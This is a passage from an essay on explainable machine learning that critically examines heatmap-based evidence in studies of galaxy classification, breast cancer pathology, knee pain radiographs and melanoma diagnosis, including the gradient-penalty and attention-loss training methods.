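Bhambra and colleagues, who measured bar lengths on heatmaps, also compared their networks' answers with the volunteers' votes. The networks' answers about whether a galaxy had any visible features, such as a bar or spiral arms, differed from the volunteers' most popular answer for 8% of galaxies, or about 4,900. The team presented two of these galaxies and agreed with the networks' answers on both.

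Only 39% of volunteers had called the first galaxy smooth (without such features), while the networks' output for "smooth" was 72%. The team suspected that neighbouring objects had misled the volunteers. For the second galaxy, 40% had voted "smooth", which the team treated as the consensus, while the networks' output for "features" was 53%. Both figures are close to an even split, so the second galaxy is weak evidence that the volunteers or the networks made a mistake.

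The networks had learned to predict how volunteers would vote, although the paper describes their outputs as confidence. An output of 72% is therefore a prediction that about 72% of volunteers would call the galaxy smooth, and it was wrong by 33 percentage points. The networks could still be right about the galaxy. They learned from votes on thousands of other galaxies, so something unusual that misled people in this image might have had little effect on the prediction.

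The heatmap for the first galaxy showed no structure except a slight concentration in the centre. It would look like this if the galaxy were smooth, but also if the networks had missed faint spiral arms. Before giving the images to the networks, the team had shrunk them from 424 to 224 pixels across, which may have removed some detail.

The second heatmap highlighted what looked like a ring or a lane of dust. This is more helpful because it shows people where to look. But if they see a ring there, the image itself is their evidence that the volunteers were wrong. The heatmap can suggest why the networks gave an answer, but it can't show that the answer is right.

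Bhambra and colleagues also chose these galaxies by hand and judged them knowing the networks' answers. A fairer test would give specialists sharper images of a random sample of the disputed galaxies, mixed with undisputed ones, and hide all earlier answers. Researchers could also blank out the neighbouring objects and ask new volunteers to vote. The team mentions asking volunteers for their reasons on the project's forum, but people's explanations of their own judgements may be inaccurate, as Nisbett and Wilson argued.

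### Features that experts had not used

Pathologists grade a breast cancer by examining a few features of the tissue under a microscope, and doctors use the grade to estimate how aggressive the cancer is. In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) looked for other useful features. Their program, C-Path, measured 6,642 features of the epithelium, which contains the cancer cells, and of the stroma, the supporting tissue around them. A model combined the measurements into a score for each patient.

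The score was strongly associated with survival among 248 patients in the Netherlands and 328 in Vancouver. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for clinical, pathological and molecular factors, so the score added to the information doctors already had. Three features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than the features of the epithelium were. Standard grading concentrates on the cancer cells themselves, so this is good evidence that a feature outside the usual criterion can be valid.

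The second group of patients is important because the program measured so many features. Even if none of the 6,642 had anything to do with survival, about 332 would pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. A chance pattern in one group would be unlikely to appear in the other. The researchers had defined every measurement themselves, so they didn't need a heatmap to learn what the model used.

A network that finds its own features is harder to learn from. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes one that learned to predict patients' reports of knee pain from radiographs. During training, it also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for. The researchers trained it on 25,049 radiographs from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295. Its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists'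 standard grade of osteoarthritis.

The researchers wanted to know why Black patients reported more pain than other patients with the same grade. Before adjustment, the average difference was 10.6 points on the pain scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced it by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1. This suggests that the grade misses physical causes of pain that are visible on the radiographs.

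Adjusting for the network's prediction would also shrink the difference if the network had learned to recognise a patient's race and simply predicted more pain for Black patients. But the researchers found that it predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups. They also retrained it without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. That version still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the difference as the grade did.

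Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients did better still, at 4.9 times on average. The improvement could come from detecting kinds of damage more common in Black patients' knees, but some of it might come from recognising race.

The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network used. The standard grade and other features that radiologists commonly measure explained 73% of the variation in its predictions, so radiologists already knew much of what it had learned. The result is evidence that the standard grade is incomplete, but it doesn't give radiologists a new feature to look for.

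In some tasks, experts have no visual criterion to compare with the model's. A galaxy's metallicity is the proportion of its matter made of elements heavier than helium, and astronomers normally measure it from a spectrum. *Visualizing deep learning with galaxies, part 2* describes a small network that learned to separate galaxies of high and low metallicity from images alone, with about 95% accuracy. Leaving out the galaxies in between made the task easier, so the accuracy doesn't apply to typical galaxies. The two classes were at least 0.4 apart on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 2.5.

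For one galaxy that the network confidently placed in the high class, the Grad-CAM map for that class highlighted the bright centre, and the map for the low class highlighted the blue outer arms. Nobody can score these maps against experts' outlines, but astronomers can ask whether the maps reveal anything new. Massive galaxies tend to be brighter and richer in heavy elements, so the network might be estimating mass from brightness. If it could still separate the classes among galaxies of the same mass, it would have to be using something else as well.

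### Penalising the wrong reasons

Researchers can also try to prevent a mismatch during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for relying on parts of the input that an expert had marked as irrelevant. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong answers. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of that class. The second term penalises gradients only at pixels the expert marked as irrelevant. Aₙⱼ is 1 if pixel j of image n was marked this way and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the weights θᵢ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

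With two classes, the derivative in the second term is (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂xₙⱼ, where p is the predicted probability of one class and z is its log odds. Suppose a classifier gives a galaxy a 90% probability of being barred, and brightening a pixel of empty sky changes the log odds at a rate of 2. That pixel adds (−0.8 × 2)², or 2.56, before multiplication by λ₁, while a pixel on the bar adds nothing.

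Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients in irrelevant places instead of rewarding them in relevant ones. Saturation can make a gradient small even at a relevant pixel, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient there should be.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When training penalized reliance on the squares, test accuracy rose to 96%, matching what the same design reached on ordinary digits. This is convincing evidence that the penalty reduced reliance on the squares, because it comes from changing the squares rather than from looking at heatmaps.

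The method requires someone to know which pixels are irrelevant. Choosing the strength of the penalty also takes care, because a network that used the misleading squares would score better on validation images that contained the same squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the term for wrong answers.

When nobody knows the right reasons, one proposed method is to train a series of networks, penalising each for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then compare the rules the networks learned. In one test, a network could sort tiny coloured images into two classes using either the corners or three pixels in the top row. The first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, as expected if only those two rules work.

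On the digits, one extra round restored normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares, although some later networks began using them again. For galaxies, a similar series could show whether a classifier can do equally well with or without the bar.

### A melanoma system trained on dermatologists' criteria

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) rewarded a network for matching the regions that experts marked. They asked 14 dermatologists to explain the diagnoses of 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi (harmless moles). The dermatologists chose features from a list, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, and marked where they saw them. The dermatologists already knew each diagnosis, so the reasons they gave may differ from those they would use to reach one.

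The network predicts the listed features, and the system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. Training minimises the error in those predictions plus ten times an attention loss. That loss is 1 minus the average overlap between the network's Grad-CAM maps and the dermatologists' regions, where overlap is the Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ / (Σⱼ aⱼ + Σⱼ hⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the map's value at pixel j, and hⱼ is 1 inside the dermatologists' region and 0 outside it. Two 1,000-pixel regions that share 500 pixels have a Dice coefficient of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.33.

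The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. Chanda and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that explainable models must be less accurate. But the test set contained only 200 lesions, and the 95% confidence intervals extended more than five percentage points in each direction, so the system could still be moderately less or more accurate than the ordinary network.

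The overlap between Grad-CAM maps and regions marked by clinicians in a separate study was 0.48 for the new system and 0.39 for the ordinary network. Average attribution was 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it for the new system, and 4.1 times as high for the ordinary network. The paper concludes that the ordinary network had learned false associations more often. However, training had rewarded the new system for producing maps like these, so the difference may partly reflect a change in the maps rather than in the features the system relies on.

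The network also learned one expert's habit. Its most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma, because one of the 14 dermatologists had chosen that explanation for most nevi. Many of the clinicians in the study disagreed with it.

Of the 116 clinicians in that study, 109 completed a first round without help and averaged 66.2% balanced accuracy. All 116 then saw the system's diagnoses, which raised the average to 72.3%. In the last round they also saw explanations, and the average was 73.2%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Yet the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63% without. That difference could be due to chance, but the study provides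 no evidence that explanations helped clinicians notice the system's mistakes.

The same research group later reported that the system had not worked well enough on new data, because it could learn only from images that dermatologists had annotated. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) added a separate output for the diagnosis, which could also learn from images without annotations. On images from the same sources as the training data, the new system's balanced accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from a clinic left out of training, the new system scored 76.9% and the ordinary network 77.1%, so training on dermatologists' criteria gave no measurable advantage there.

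The separate output also weakens the explanations. In the 2024 system, the predicted features determined the diagnosis, so changing a predicted feature could change the diagnosis. In the later system, both outputs use the same internal features, but the network can base a melanoma diagnosis on features that are missing from its list of visible signs.

In a new study, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy when they saw only the later system's diagnoses and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a statistically significant increase. But they saw the same 16 images in both rounds, always with the explanations second, so seeing the images again might account for some of the increase. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors seldom remember medical images well.

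### Checking a model trained to produce agreeing maps

A match between a model's heatmaps and the regions experts use can be evidence that the model uses those regions too, provided that it wasn't trained to produce the match and the other premises hold. If it was trained that way, a match is expected whether the training changed what the model relies on or only what its heatmaps highlight, and the same kind of heatmap can't show which happened.

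Gradients describe only a model's response to very small changes, although Ross and colleagues argue that they are necessarily faithful to the model. Suppose a network treats every square darker than mid-grey as one signal and every lighter square as another. Its output stays constant on either side of the threshold, so its gradient is zero for almost every image and the gradient penalty is almost zero too. But replacing a dark square with a light one would change the network's answer.

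Grad-CAM leaves a different loophole. Its grid is coarse, so a cell inside a mole can carry information about a pen mark beside the mole. A network could use that information to rely on the pen mark and still satisfy the attention loss. Its maps would agree with the dermatologists' regions, and the ratio of attribution inside the mole to attribution outside it would be high.

Even if the network ignored everything outside the experts' region, it could still use noise or sharpness inside it. A different attribution method might reveal some of these problems, because training didn't directly reward its maps, but it could also miss the same problems as the first method.

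Changing the input provides an independent test. Chanda and colleagues' 2024 paper includes a deletion test that scrambles the highlighted pixels. This can show that the highlighted region matters, but it can't rule out that the network also uses the rest of the image. To test the rest, researchers can keep each mole the same and replace the skin around it, with and without pen marks, for both the constrained and the ordinary network. If the constrained network's predictions change less, training has reduced its reliance on the surroundings.

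Researchers can test whether the classifier relies on a feature that dermatologists look for inside the mole by removing a grey pattern while keeping the mole's outline and average colour the same. In the 2024 system, the output for grey patterns should fall while the outputs for unrelated features stay nearly the same. The diagnosis should change only if the number of melanoma features drops below two.
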